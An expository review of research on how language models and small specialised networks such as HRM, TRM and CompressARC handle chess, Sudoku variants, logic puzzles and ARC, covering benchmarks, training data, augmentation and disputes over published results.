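
### What training on chess achieves

Experiments with deliberate training show how far a model can get at chess. In the most extreme case, the model learns nothing else. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce the judgements of the chess engine Stockfish, and Liu and colleagues describe the result as grandmaster-level play. The network is tiny by the standards of language models, so a lack of size doesn't explain why general models are uneven at chess. However, it can't hold a conversation, and it learned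 from the engine's evaluations rather than from ordinary game records.

Liu and colleagues wanted to find out whether a general model could learn chess as well. They started with Qwen3-8B, which was close to the bottom of their own ranking, and trained it in three stages:

1. The model studied conversations about the rules and tactics of chess.
2. It learned from selected games that other language models had played in *ChessArena*, with their reasoning.
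3. It practised by reinforcement learning, with Stockfish as the verifier and the same method of comparing several attempts that DeepSeek used for R1.

The table shows the model's progress. A "top move" is one of Stockfish's three best moves. A random player picks one 14.8% of the time. The random player is rated 1524 on this scale, so the ratings are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

| Qwen3-8B | Rating | Top move, with a list of legal moves | Top move, without a list | Legal move, without a list |
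|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1335 | 13.4% | 2.1% | 9.8% |
| After stages 1 and 2 | 1612 | 23.4% | 13.3% | 66.3% |
| After stage 3 | 1776 | 40.2% | 20.2% | 87.6% |

A small team trained a model that had lost to an opponent playing random moves until it was roughly level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1819, when both had the list of legal moves. This suggests that many general models played badly because nobody had trained them to play, not because they couldn't learn.

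The improvement was narrow, though. The trained model solved only 10.5% of the puzzles, and it found a top move only half as often without a list of legal moves as with one. When asked to list a piece's legal moves, it gave correct answers 51.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 52.6% after. It had become much better at picking a good move from a list, but not much better at the rules. Liu and colleagues concede that the model may still depend on memorisation.

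They also report that the chess training improved the model's results in programming, competition mathematics and logic puzzles, so chess, like logic puzzles, may be worth practising for its effect on other skills.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues reported a clearer limit in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025). They had a chess network grade each move by its quality, so a model could learn from a move that was merely better than its others. This often worked better than marking moves as right or wrong, but all their models stopped improving far below expert level. Hwang and colleagues attribute the limit to the base models' poor understanding of chess, which reinforcement learning alone may not fix. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest giving their own model more pretraining on chess before the practice begins.

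## What made Sudoku variants hard for language models when their answers are easy to check?

A Sudoku solver can check its own finished answer, whereas a chess player needs an engine to do so. Yet language models were failing to solve most 9×9 grids well into 2025.

The check takes only 243 look-ups, three for each cell, and a comparison with the printed clues. Some AI systems change those clues. In *MMGR* (2025), a test of image and video generators, GPT-image-1.5 did so in all of its 9×9 grids.

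Finding the right grid can take much more work than checking it. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) uses Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles with about 56 blank cells on average. There are 9⁵⁶, or roughly 3 × 10⁵³, ways to write digits into 56 cells, and only one is the solution.

Computer scientists describe this asymmetry by considering grids of any size. Generalised Sudoku, with boxes of n by n cells and n² different digits, is NP-complete. This means that the time needed to check an answer grows only modestly with the size of the grid, and that a method that solved every grid in similarly modest time would also solve thousands of other easily checked problems. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. But the result is about how difficulty grows with grid size, so it doesn't mean that a 9×9 puzzle is hard for a computer.

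### Why a short program finds Sudoku easy

A program can avoid nearly all of the 10⁵³ possibilities by giving up on a partial grid as soon as it breaks a rule:

```
solve(grid):
    if no cell is empty, return the grid
    choose the empty cell with the fewest legal digits
    for each legal digit:
        write the digit in the cell
        if solve(grid) succeeds, return the result
        erase the digit
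    report failure
```

Often only one digit is legal, so the program doesn't need to guess. When it guesses wrong, it erases the guess and everything that followed from it. An ordinary computer usually finishes in a fraction of a second.

A language model that works in text cannot erase anything. When it withdraws a digit, that digit and all the deductions based on it stay in the text, and the model has to track which deductions still hold. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a case study with two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The ordinary version filled 12 of 45 empty cells correctly. The reasoning version filled 28, then hit a contradiction, tried to backtrack, and lost track of which cells it had changed. The puzzle appears to be the one in Wikipedia's article on Sudoku, which also shows the solution, so exposure to the answer was evidently not enough to solve it.

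Larger models did no better in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025). GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved none of 1,000 ordinary 9×9 puzzles, and the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 solved none of ten. But the instructions made the task harder than necessary by forbidding backtracking and allowing only the 81 digits as output. GPT-4o answered in 1.6 seconds on average, which left it no time to work through a puzzle. The reasoning models took four to nine minutes, but a model that could solve one in five puzzles would still have about a 10% chance of solving none of the ten.

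### What the variants add

A Sudoku variant keeps the grid and adds rules. In Killer Sudoku, the digits in an outlined cage must add up to a given total. In other variants, digits along a "thermometer" must increase, or digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base. Setters combine such rules or invent new ones, and by May 2025 they had published more than 27,000 variants on the German puzzle site Logic Masters. In one of them, the solver must first work out a rat's path through a maze of teleporters.

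Many variants start with an empty grid, so the usual techniques have nothing to work on. The solver first has to find what enthusiasts call the *break-in*, an insight into how the rules interact that forces the first digits. Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025), in *Sudoku-Bench*, explain the break-in of a puzzle called *Ascension*. It has arrows, and it also forbids equal digits a knight's move apart:

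1. Take one of the circled digits. It must appear again in a neighbouring box, but the rules leave only two cells for it there, both on the arrow of another circle.
2. Digits on an arrow are smaller than the digit in its circle, so the second circle must be larger than the first. The same pattern repeats, giving a chain of five circles whose digits increase.
3. The second circle is the sum of two digits, one of which equals the first circle, itself a sum of two digits. Three larger circles follow, so the second can't exceed 6. Seely and colleagues conclude that 6 is the only value that fits.
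4. The last three circles must then be 7, 8 and 9.

An expert solver found this in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in about 35. The rules are common and setters rate the puzzle as easy, but the rules interact in a way unique to this puzzle. A model could know every standard technique and still have no ready-made way to start. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the constraints correctly, then resorted to guessing and made no progress.

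A trainer can still check the answer as easily as before. Each puzzle has one solution, so a program can compare the submitted digits with the stored ones without interpreting the rules. But the solver has to apply the written rules itself, and if it misreads one, it will misapply that rule again when it checks its answer.

### Sudoku-Bench

Sakana AI (2025), a research company in Tokyo, announced Sudoku-Bench in March 2025, and Seely and colleagues published the full results in May. The test has 100 puzzles. Simon Anthony and Mark Goodliffe, who solve variants on the YouTube channel *Cracking the Cryptic*, chose 50 of the 9×9 puzzles. Another 20 are hard ordinary Sudokus made by hand at Nikoli, the publisher that popularised the puzzle in Japan. The other 30 are smaller, so that weaker models can solve some of them. Models receive each puzzle as text, with lines and dots written as cell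 coordinates, because even o3 had trouble reading the positions from a picture.

Seely and colleagues tested models in two settings. In the *single-shot* setting, the model returns the whole solution in one reply. In the *multi-step* setting, it commits to at least one digit per reply, receives the updated grid and continues until it completes the grid or places a wrong digit. It can revise its choice any number of times before committing to a digit.

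The table shows single-shot results for three models. The third column gives the number of ways to fill a grid of that size under ordinary rules.

| Grid | Puzzles | Valid filled grids | o3-mini, high effort | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 15 | 288 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| 6×6 | 15 | about 28 million | 6.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 9×9 | 70 | about 6.7 × 10²¹ | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
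| All | 100 | – | 14% | 11% | 2% |

The multi-step setting made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro again solved 11 of the 100 puzzles, and on 9×9 grids it placed an average of 1.8 correct digits before its first mistake. Seely and colleagues infer that the models' main difficulty was finding the break-in.

Unfamiliar rules can't be the whole explanation, because 20 of the 9×9 puzzles were ordinary Sudokus. Only one of the 13 models, o3-mini, solved any 9×9 puzzles in the single-shot setting, and it solved two. The 4×4 puzzles also had extra rules, yet the better models solved most of them. Unfamiliar rules were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for failure, though they caused some errors. Models sometimes responded that information was missing, which Seely and colleagues attribute to variants having few or no starting digits and being rarer than ordinary Sudoku in training data. In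 one of Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details*, the model's response begins with a plan to look for "naked singles" and "hidden singles", standard techniques that depend largely on digits already in the grid.

Models most often failed by confidently giving a wrong solution. According to Sakana AI, they place digits that each look consistent until a contradiction appears near the end. Some then present the nearly complete grid, and others declare the puzzle impossible.

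According to the newsletter Generative AI Art, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved 33% of the puzzles and was the first AI to solve a full 9×9 Sudoku. But o3-mini had already solved two 9×9 puzzles in the same benchmark. The claim that GPT-5 was first might still be true of 9×9 variants if o3-mini's two were ordinary Sudokus. GPT-5's score is too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do.

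### Solving by hand and solving with code

All of these scores are for unaided solving, where the model has to do the whole search in its own text. A model that can run code only has to translate the rules into a form that a solver accepts.

In *Solving a corn puzzle with CP-SAT* (patrick, 2026), Claude had trouble describing a puzzle accurately, but not searching for a solution. The blogger had a 3D-printed puzzle in which pieces shaped like clusters of corn kernels must cover a cob without gaps or overlaps. He expected to write a backtracking search himself, but asked Claude instead. Claude misread some of the piece shapes in his photographs, and he had to correct them. It then wrote a short script for CP-SAT, a free Google program that finds values satisfying a list of constraints, and the script solved the puzzle.

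Seely and colleagues expect the same with Sudoku. A solver makes ordinary puzzles straightforward, along with variants that use only standard rules, including *Ascension*. The suggestion in Sakana AI's announcement that the hardest variants defy search algorithms can therefore apply only to some of them. A third group remains difficult even with code, because its rules are hard to express as formal constraints. The benchmark doesn't measure this difficulty separately, because Seely and colleagues chose the puzzles for testing models without tools.

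A model that can do the search without code also has little commercial value, because a customer who needs a schedule or a seating plan can have a model write constraint-solving code. Developers might still want models to learn the skill as practice in long, careful reasoning.

### How accuracy falls as the answer space grows

Sudoku-Bench's larger puzzles are also more intricate, so the benchmark can't show how much size alone matters. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of 1,000 computer-generated logic puzzles of one type. In each puzzle, the solver works out who lives in each house in a row, what they drink, which pet they keep and so on, using clues such as "the cat owner lives directly left of the tea drinker". With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)^M possible answers, because each attribute can be arranged in N! ways. Two houses with two attributes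 allow 4 possible answers, and six houses with six attributes allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved about 97% of the puzzles with fewer than a thousand possible answers, but only a little over 40% of those with more than ten billion. The accuracy of GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, fell from about 80% to under 1%. The puzzles all had the same format, and a program could check the largest almost as quickly as the smallest. Reasoning at length let o1 handle larger puzzles before its accuracy fell, but did not prevent the fall.

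In an even more controlled experiment, Davis and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on Sudoku. Each copy practised on 1,000 grids with a fixed number of randomly placed blanks, then tried new grids of the same kind. It had to write out the solution without any working first.

| Blank cells | Correct at first attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 84.1% |
| 16 | 55.9% |
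| 32 | 8.7% |
| 45 to 64 (the original hard puzzles) | 0% |

The rules, the check and the number of practice puzzles were the same in every row. If the model had made mistakes at a constant rate per blank, 55.9% at 16 blanks would imply about 31% at 32. The actual result was much worse, presumably because each blank is harder to work out when more of its neighbours are also blank. A specialised network with a thousandth as many parameters solved almost all the original puzzles by searching step by step, so a neural network can learn to solve them.

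### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known paper on puzzles of adjustable size is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They tested pairs of models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, in which one model reasoned at length and the other did not. The four puzzles included a river crossing and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They made each puzzle harder by adding disks, travellers or other pieces.

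On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit that reasoning only delays.

Unlike Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi requires no search. A short rule gives every move, but the solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The collapse occurred even when the prompt included the rule, so the models' difficulty was in carrying out a known procedure without error.

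*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days. Its human author, who signs the acknowledgements as Alex, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections:

- **Output limits.** The test required every move in writing. At five tokens per move, a 15-disk solution would take more than 160,000 tokens, more than the models could write.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** Some river crossings had no solution. With a boat for three, six or more pairs of travellers cannot cross under the rules, and the scoring program marked the models wrong for failing to do the impossible.
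- **A poor measure of difficulty.** The number of moves says little about how hard they are to find. The Tower of Hanoi has long solutions and a simple rule, while a river crossing can be short and require search.

The second objection is decisive for the river crossings it covers. The first explains failures with very tall towers but not the start of the decline, since the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks would fit within the limit. In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. But on the Tower of Hanoi, models still began to fail at around eight disks, even when they could produce the solution in stages. The apparent failure at large river crossings therefore came from the test, but the models did have a weakness in long, exact execution,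 which the output limit had hidden.

Tests still don't separate errors in reasoning from errors in typing out the answer. In October 2026, Davis and colleagues asked three leading models to mark the shortest path through 50 mazes of 30 by 30 characters. Each model returned between 16 and 18 malformed grids, nearly always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. In some of these cases, the model might have found the path but failed because it dropped a space.

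### Familiarity or length of search

Language models can find ordinary Sudoku harder than less familiar puzzles. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested models on Sudoku and 19 other kinds of logic puzzle, all checkable by program, with 15 puzzles of each kind. The best model solved every Norinori, in which the player shades pairs of cells, and 87% of the Shikaku puzzles, in which the player divides a grid into rectangles. It solved only five of the 15 Sudokus, although Sudoku is surely far more common in training data. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had seen Sudoku-like problems in training. It solved all the 4×4 grids but could not reliably solve 9×9 ones.

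Davis and colleagues compared hard ordinary Sudokus with an obscure variant, Snowflake Sudoku, whose cells form hexagons and take digits from 1 to 6. Every Snowflake puzzle has its own layout, which the prompt describes by listing the groups of cells in which no digit may repeat. The table shows results for 50 puzzles of each kind in October 2026, without tools.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Average tokens | Snowflake | Average tokens |
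|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | 100% | 2,303 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | 100% | 3,797 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | 96% | 2,447 |

The models had much more trouble with the familiar puzzle, Sudoku-Extreme, than with Snowflake. Sudoku-Extreme contains puzzles that need long chains of deduction, whereas a simple solver needs a median of three guesses for the Snowflake puzzles. The models also wrote more text for Sudoku-Extreme. These results fit an explanation based on search length much better than one based on familiarity, though familiarity could still matter between two puzzles that need equally long searches.

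A puzzle with a longer solution does not always need a longer search. Waugh found that the number of moves in a solution explained only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle, while the amount by which a standard compression program could shrink the list of moves explained about 39%. A solution with a repetitive pattern compresses well, and a model can extend the pattern once it has found it, but a solution that hardly compresses needs a new decision at almost every step.

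More reasoning helped a great deal. GPT-5.2 solved one of Waugh's 300 puzzles with reasoning switched off and 27% at maximum effort. It might have solved more, since 35% of the requests at that setting failed before returning an answer, apparently because the server cut them off after two or three hours. According to Waugh, models released before late 2024 solved almost nothing.

A tool that checked the board also helped. It showed the model which rule it had broken and where, so the model could correct the mistake. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2's score rose from 20% to 56% with the tool. The feedback may have made up for unreliable self-checking, but the tool also came with dozens of extra turns, and Waugh did not test the feedback and the extra turns separately.

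Even the models of October 2026 did not reliably check their work. At least 19 of the wrong Sudoku grids they gave Davis and colleagues repeated a digit in a row, column or box. Other failures happened before there was a finished grid to check, as when Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of its 100,000 tokens on 14 of the 50 puzzles.

### Whether developers trained on Sudoku

AI developers were already training models on ordinary Sudoku by 2025. ByteDance had disclosed that it trained a reasoning model on computer-generated Sudokus, and the public SynLogic collection also included them. *From Zero to Sudoku Hero*, by the chip company Cerebras, describes how the company used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3-8B on 9×9 grids.

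Developers also had material for training on variants. To help train reasoning models, Sakana AI released the benchmark with transcripts of more than 2,000 hours of Anthony and Goodliffe explaining their deductions aloud, and about two million of their moves. A model trained on the transcripts would have practised on the same kind of puzzle as the benchmark's, and possibly on some of the same puzzles, since their channel features puzzles from the test. GPT-5's 33% therefore can't be assumed to show skill at unfamiliar rules, though the score is no evidence that OpenAI used the transcripts.

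The Snowflake results are more informative, because few developers would have had a reason to train models on that variant. In April 2026, Davis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 200 Snowflake puzzles and 200 from Sudoku-Extreme, and none of the models solved any. If the later models had improved only through training on ordinary Sudoku, their near-perfect scores on Snowflake would be surprising. A general gain in careful reasoning explains those scores more easily, as does training on many kinds of constraint puzzle.

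The size of the gain is doubtful, however. The April Snowflake set came from an earlier generator and included some puzzles with extra digits filled in, which should have made them easier. It is hard to believe that leading models could solve none of the April puzzles if their successors needed only a few thousand tokens for harder ones six months later. The October run used high reasoning effort, and the April run may not have. Changing that setting alone raised GPT-5.2's score on Waugh's puzzles from almost nothing to 27%, so it may also explain some of the apparent progress between April and October.

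## How much data does a small specialised network need to learn these puzzles?

Language models' failures at hard Sudokus could mean that the puzzle is hard for neural networks to learn, or that developers haven't fitted their models to it. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a small network from scratch on only one kind of puzzle. If it learns from a modest number of examples, the puzzle can't be very hard to learn.

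Two such networks became well known in 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the first in June. This network has 27 million parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Four months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reduced the design to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 to 7 million.

### How the networks revise an answer

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module and a slow one. Wang and colleagues modelled the two speeds on the brain. Each module keeps a hidden state, an array of numbers that holds its intermediate results. The fast module updates its state several times, then the slow module updates its own state once, using the result. After a few such cycles, the network produces a complete answer from the slow state. The next round starts from the final states of the previous one, so the network can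 revise its answer.

TRM drops the biology and uses one two-layer network for both jobs. It works with the question, a current answer and a hidden state. For Sudoku, the procedure is:

1. The answer and the hidden state start at fixed initial values.
2. The network updates the hidden state six times, each time from the question, the current answer and the previous hidden state.
3. It updates the answer once, from the previous answer and the hidden state.
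4. Steps 2 and 3 run three times in all, which completes a round.
5. In training, a program compares the answer with the correct solution after each round and adjusts the network.
6. The next round continues from the current answer and hidden state, for up to 16 rounds. In training, a second output estimates whether the answer is already right, and if so, the program moves on to another puzzle.

A test puzzle therefore passes through the same two layers 336 times. Unlike a language model working in text, TRM can change any cell of the grid in every round.

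Both networks learn from complete solutions, whereas RLVR uses only a verifier's check of each attempt. Their results therefore show how easily a network can learn a puzzle when it is given the answers, which an ordinary solver can supply for Sudoku and mazes.

### Scores beside the language models of 2025

| System | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
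| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | undisclosed | 0% | 0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | – | – | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Plain Transformer | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5 to 7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

The small networks trained on 1,000 puzzles for Sudoku and 1,000 for mazes. For ARC, they trained on 960 tasks for the first set and 1,280 for the second. The mazes are 30 by 30 cells, and the shortest route through each is more than 110 steps long. The Sudokus are harder than most published ones. A good solver program has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times on a Sudoku-Extreme puzzle, compared with 0.45 times on a handmade puzzle from Sudoku-Bench.

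HRM scored 55% on Sudoku with 1,000 examples. Its nearly perfect results came from experiments with 3.8 million puzzles, although Wang and colleagues' abstract says it achieved them with only 1,000 examples.

The ARC comparison somewhat favours the small networks, because their scores are for public evaluation tasks, while the language models' scores are from the official leaderboard. HRM scored 32% on the first set and 2% on the second when ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize considered the drop from HRM's public score larger than usual, but would have expected 10% or less on the first set if HRM had merely overfitted to the public tasks.

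The plain Transformer in the table has the same size and training data as HRM but answers in a single pass. It solved no Sudokus after training on 1,000, and only 16.9% after training on 3.8 million. More data helped far less than repeated revision did. Davis and colleagues found the same pattern with their own Sudoku network, which passes its state through the same layers 16 times. When they cut this to a single pass, its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48%, and training on the full collection of puzzles did not make up the difference.

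### Why a thousand Sudokus can be enough

The networks were trained on many more than 1,000 grids, because the standard training set includes 1,000 altered copies of each Sudoku. This technique, called data augmentation, uses variations of existing puzzles instead of collecting more. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku gives another valid puzzle, and making the same swap in the original solution gives the new solution. Exchanging two rows in the same band of three, in both the puzzle and its solution, also works. In principle, one puzzle has about 1.2 trillion such versions. The person who chooses the alterations has to know that they keep the puzzle valid, so augmentation also passes on knowledge of the rules through examples.

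Even without this help, it takes few examples to identify the rules of Sudoku. They are equivalent to a list of 810 pairs of cells, out of 3,240, that can never hold the same digit. In a random solved grid, any other pair matches at least one time in nine on average. After ten solved grids, about 600 of these other pairs would still never have matched, so they would look as if the rules forbade it. After 100 grids, there is only about a 1% chance that any such pair remains.

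Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training puzzles, can make up for having few originals. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports a network that trained on ten Sudokus from an easier collection, plus altered copies that preserved the rules, and solved 86.6% of new puzzles. A Transformer trained on the same data solved 27.9%, so the network's design also mattered.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) trains a model that stores a penalty for each combination of two digits in every pair of cells, about 263,000 numbers in total. Training lowers the penalties for combinations that appear in solved grids and raises those for competing ones. To solve a puzzle, the program fills the blanks at random and then changes one cell at a time, mostly in ways that reduce the total penalty. After 42 milliseconds of training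 on one graphics processor, the model solved 99.996% of Sudoku-Extreme. It can also learn from about a tenth as many puzzles as networks like TRM.

This model was not given the rules, but its design builds in the assumption that they concern pairs of cells, as Sudoku's do. Hoover and colleagues expect it to struggle with ARC and warn against treating high scores on Sudoku or mazes as a sign that a method will work on harder tasks.

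Augmentation does not always replace new puzzles. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 5,000 Sudokus with 200 augmented copies each, instead of the standard 1,000 with 1,000 copies each. Both sets contain a million examples. The network scored 96.6%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) trained the same network on the standard set, and its score peaked at 74% and ended at 15%. The two runs may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that the greater variety of puzzles helped.

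Bad augmentation can also lower a network's score. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper describes rotating and reflecting each maze to make eight versions. Many mazes have several equally short routes, and the benchmark stores only the one its generator chose by a fixed tie-breaking rule. A rotated route may break that rule, and the scoring then counts a correct route as wrong. Glass and colleagues found that TRM scored 84.6% without augmentation, 11.7% with the rotated routes, and 94.5% when they recomputed the route for every rotated maze. The published score of 85.3% is very close to the score without augmentation, so the original network may not have trained on the rotated mazes.

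### What mattered in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, reports experiments that changed one part of the system at a time. HRM's hierarchy mattered little. An ordinary Transformer of the same size, trained the same way and without any tuning, scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, similarly found that HRM did about as well on Sudoku without its slow module, and training took less than half as long.

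Repeated revision mattered much more. A second round raised the ARC score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using several rounds in training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds gained more than 15 points even when it answered after only one.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a trained copy of TRM, which scored 38.25% after its first step and 40.5% after its fourth. On Sudoku, by contrast, accuracy keeps rising with extra rounds. Glass and colleagues' simplified version of TRM solved 85% of the puzzles with 8 rounds and 97% with 64. Wang and colleagues suggest that ARC tasks need only a few transformations, whereas a hard Sudoku needs a long search.

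ARC Prize also tested where HRM's knowledge of ARC came from. The 960 training tasks for ARC-AGI-1 included the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, but not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those 400 alone, it scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on all 960. HRM therefore learned most of what it needed from the demonstrations of the tasks it was tested on. Augmentation was essential here too, but 300 augmented copies of each task worked nearly as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4%.

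### CompressARC and the shortest description

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. For each puzzle, it starts a new network of 76,000 parameters with random weights, trains it for about 20 minutes, and then discards it. CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

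CompressARC looks for the shortest computer program that prints all the grids of a puzzle, including a guess for the missing one. The idea is that a short description has to exploit the pattern that the grids share, and the same pattern should then produce the right missing grid. Searching every possible program would take far too long, so Liao and Gu consider only programs made up of a network, an input to it, and a list of corrections to its output. The length to be minimised is roughly:

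```
length = information in the input + corrections to the known grids
```

The search works like this:

1. The input starts as random noise, which costs nothing. It costs more as it comes to carry specific information, such as the position of a line.
2. The network turns the input into probabilities for the colour of every cell in every grid.
3. The program adds up the corrections. A known cell is cheap if the network gave its true colour a high probability and expensive otherwise. The missing grid needs no corrections, because there is nothing to compare it with.
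4. Small adjustments to the input and the network's weights reduce the total. This step repeats 2,000 times.
5. The network's output for the missing grid becomes the answer.

In one puzzle, lines divide each grid into boxes, and the colour of a box depends on which side of the grid it is on. Storing the colour of every cell would take a lot of information. By the end of training, the input held little more than the positions of the lines and a small table that matched colours to directions. That was enough for the network to reproduce the known grids and colour the missing one correctly.

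The method does not guarantee the shortest description, and the network's design limits which patterns it can describe briefly. For example, the network can extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

Liao and Gu built a lot of knowledge about ARC into that design. The network treats rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and has built-in operations for directions and for shifting things by one cell. Liao and Gu used the public training tasks to decide which operations to include. U-Net, a standard image network trained on the same puzzles one at a time, solved only 0.75% of them, compared with CompressARC's 20%. A solver can therefore do without many training examples if people build enough of the relevant knowledge into it.

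### One network for one format

Comparing these networks with language models is arguably unfair, because the networks' developers chose the input format, the alterations and often the architecture to suit one kind of puzzle. The version of TRM that scored 87.4% on Sudoku solved no mazes, while the version that scored 85.3% on mazes solved 74.7% of the Sudokus. Each version was also trained separately for each puzzle, so even the second needed different weights for Sudoku and mazes.

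HRM and TRM are even more restricted on ARC. They receive each test grid with a label that identifies the task, but without the task's demonstrations, so training has to link the label to the right rule. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the labels with blank or random ones, TRM's score fell from 40% to zero. TRM has to train again on a new task's demonstrations before attempting it, whereas a language model can read them in its prompt.

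Using the demonstrations is legitimate, since their purpose is to show the solver the rule. But training on a thousand altered copies of them is practice, even if nobody collected extra puzzles. TRM also solves 1,000 versions of each test grid and takes a vote, which raised its score from 29.25% to 40%. The small networks thus rely on much more puzzle-specific training and computation than their small training sets suggest.

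These results still show that a network can learn to solve hard Sudokus from a small collection of puzzles, although the objection is correct that they don't make a 7-million-parameter network a better general reasoner than a language model.

### Which results held up in 2026

Retraining the models has reproduced the main Sudoku results. Hoover and colleagues trained HRM three times, with an average accuracy of 54.6%, and got 85.7% with TRM. In Glass and colleagues' work, TRM's accuracy on new puzzles peaked at 88.3%, then fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising.

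Results on mazes are less stable. When Hoover and colleagues reran HRM on mazes with only one correct route, it averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 34 points between runs. A single published score is a poor measure of a system that varies this much. Hoover and colleagues also could not match the published scores of two newer networks, one on Sudoku and one on mazes.

Some published successes depended on more data or computation than the original setup allowed. One successor to TRM reportedly scored 97.5% on Sudoku-Extreme after training on 3.8 million different puzzles, but it never exceeded 21% when Glass and colleagues trained it on the usual 1,000. Another reportedly scored 94.2% after training on 1,000 puzzles, but it used up to 100 times as much computation per test puzzle. It averaged 71% in Glass and colleagues' version.

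Other follow-ups did much better with the original 1,000 puzzles. Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, reached 96.9% after six hours of training on one consumer graphics card. Davis and colleagues' 800,000-parameter network solved 99.999%. It rules out digits and guesses when it gets stuck. When it fails, it usually returns no answer, so it gave only 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts.

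HRM has no such safeguard. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that it tends to settle on the first stable answer it reaches, whether or not that answer is correct. Dillon found a related weakness in his basic version of this kind of network. When he relabelled the digits in the puzzles it had failed, it could solve 89% of them. Relabelling doesn't change the logic of a Sudoku, so the network had not fully learned that digits are interchangeable, despite the augmentation.

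### Data scarcity as an explanation

A shortage of data can't explain why language models failed at ordinary Sudoku. A thousand puzzles are enough for a suitable network, a program can generate any number of others, and a single researcher can do the training. The plain Transformer's results show that more puzzles alone would not have been enough. The successful networks combined practice on Sudoku with an efficient way to revise a whole grid. Language models have to revise in text, and most developers have not disclosed how much Sudoku practice their models had.

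A language model might not be able to learn Sudoku from the same thousand puzzles. The small Qwen model that Davis and colleagues trained failed to do so, but it had no augmented copies to learn from and could not work through a puzzle before answering. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what a reasoning model could learn.

For ARC, data scarcity remains a plausible explanation. Rotating or recolouring a task gives more examples of its rule but doesn't add a new rule. The 560 additional tasks raised HRM's score by about 10 points, so training on tasks with other rules helps. By November 2026, Glass and colleagues' version of TRM had reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. A deeper network with twice as much training reportedly scored 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC's 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2025 suggests that generated tasks help, though NVARC also started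 from a pretrained language model more than 500 times the size of TRM.

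## What happens when models are trained on automatically generated puzzles?

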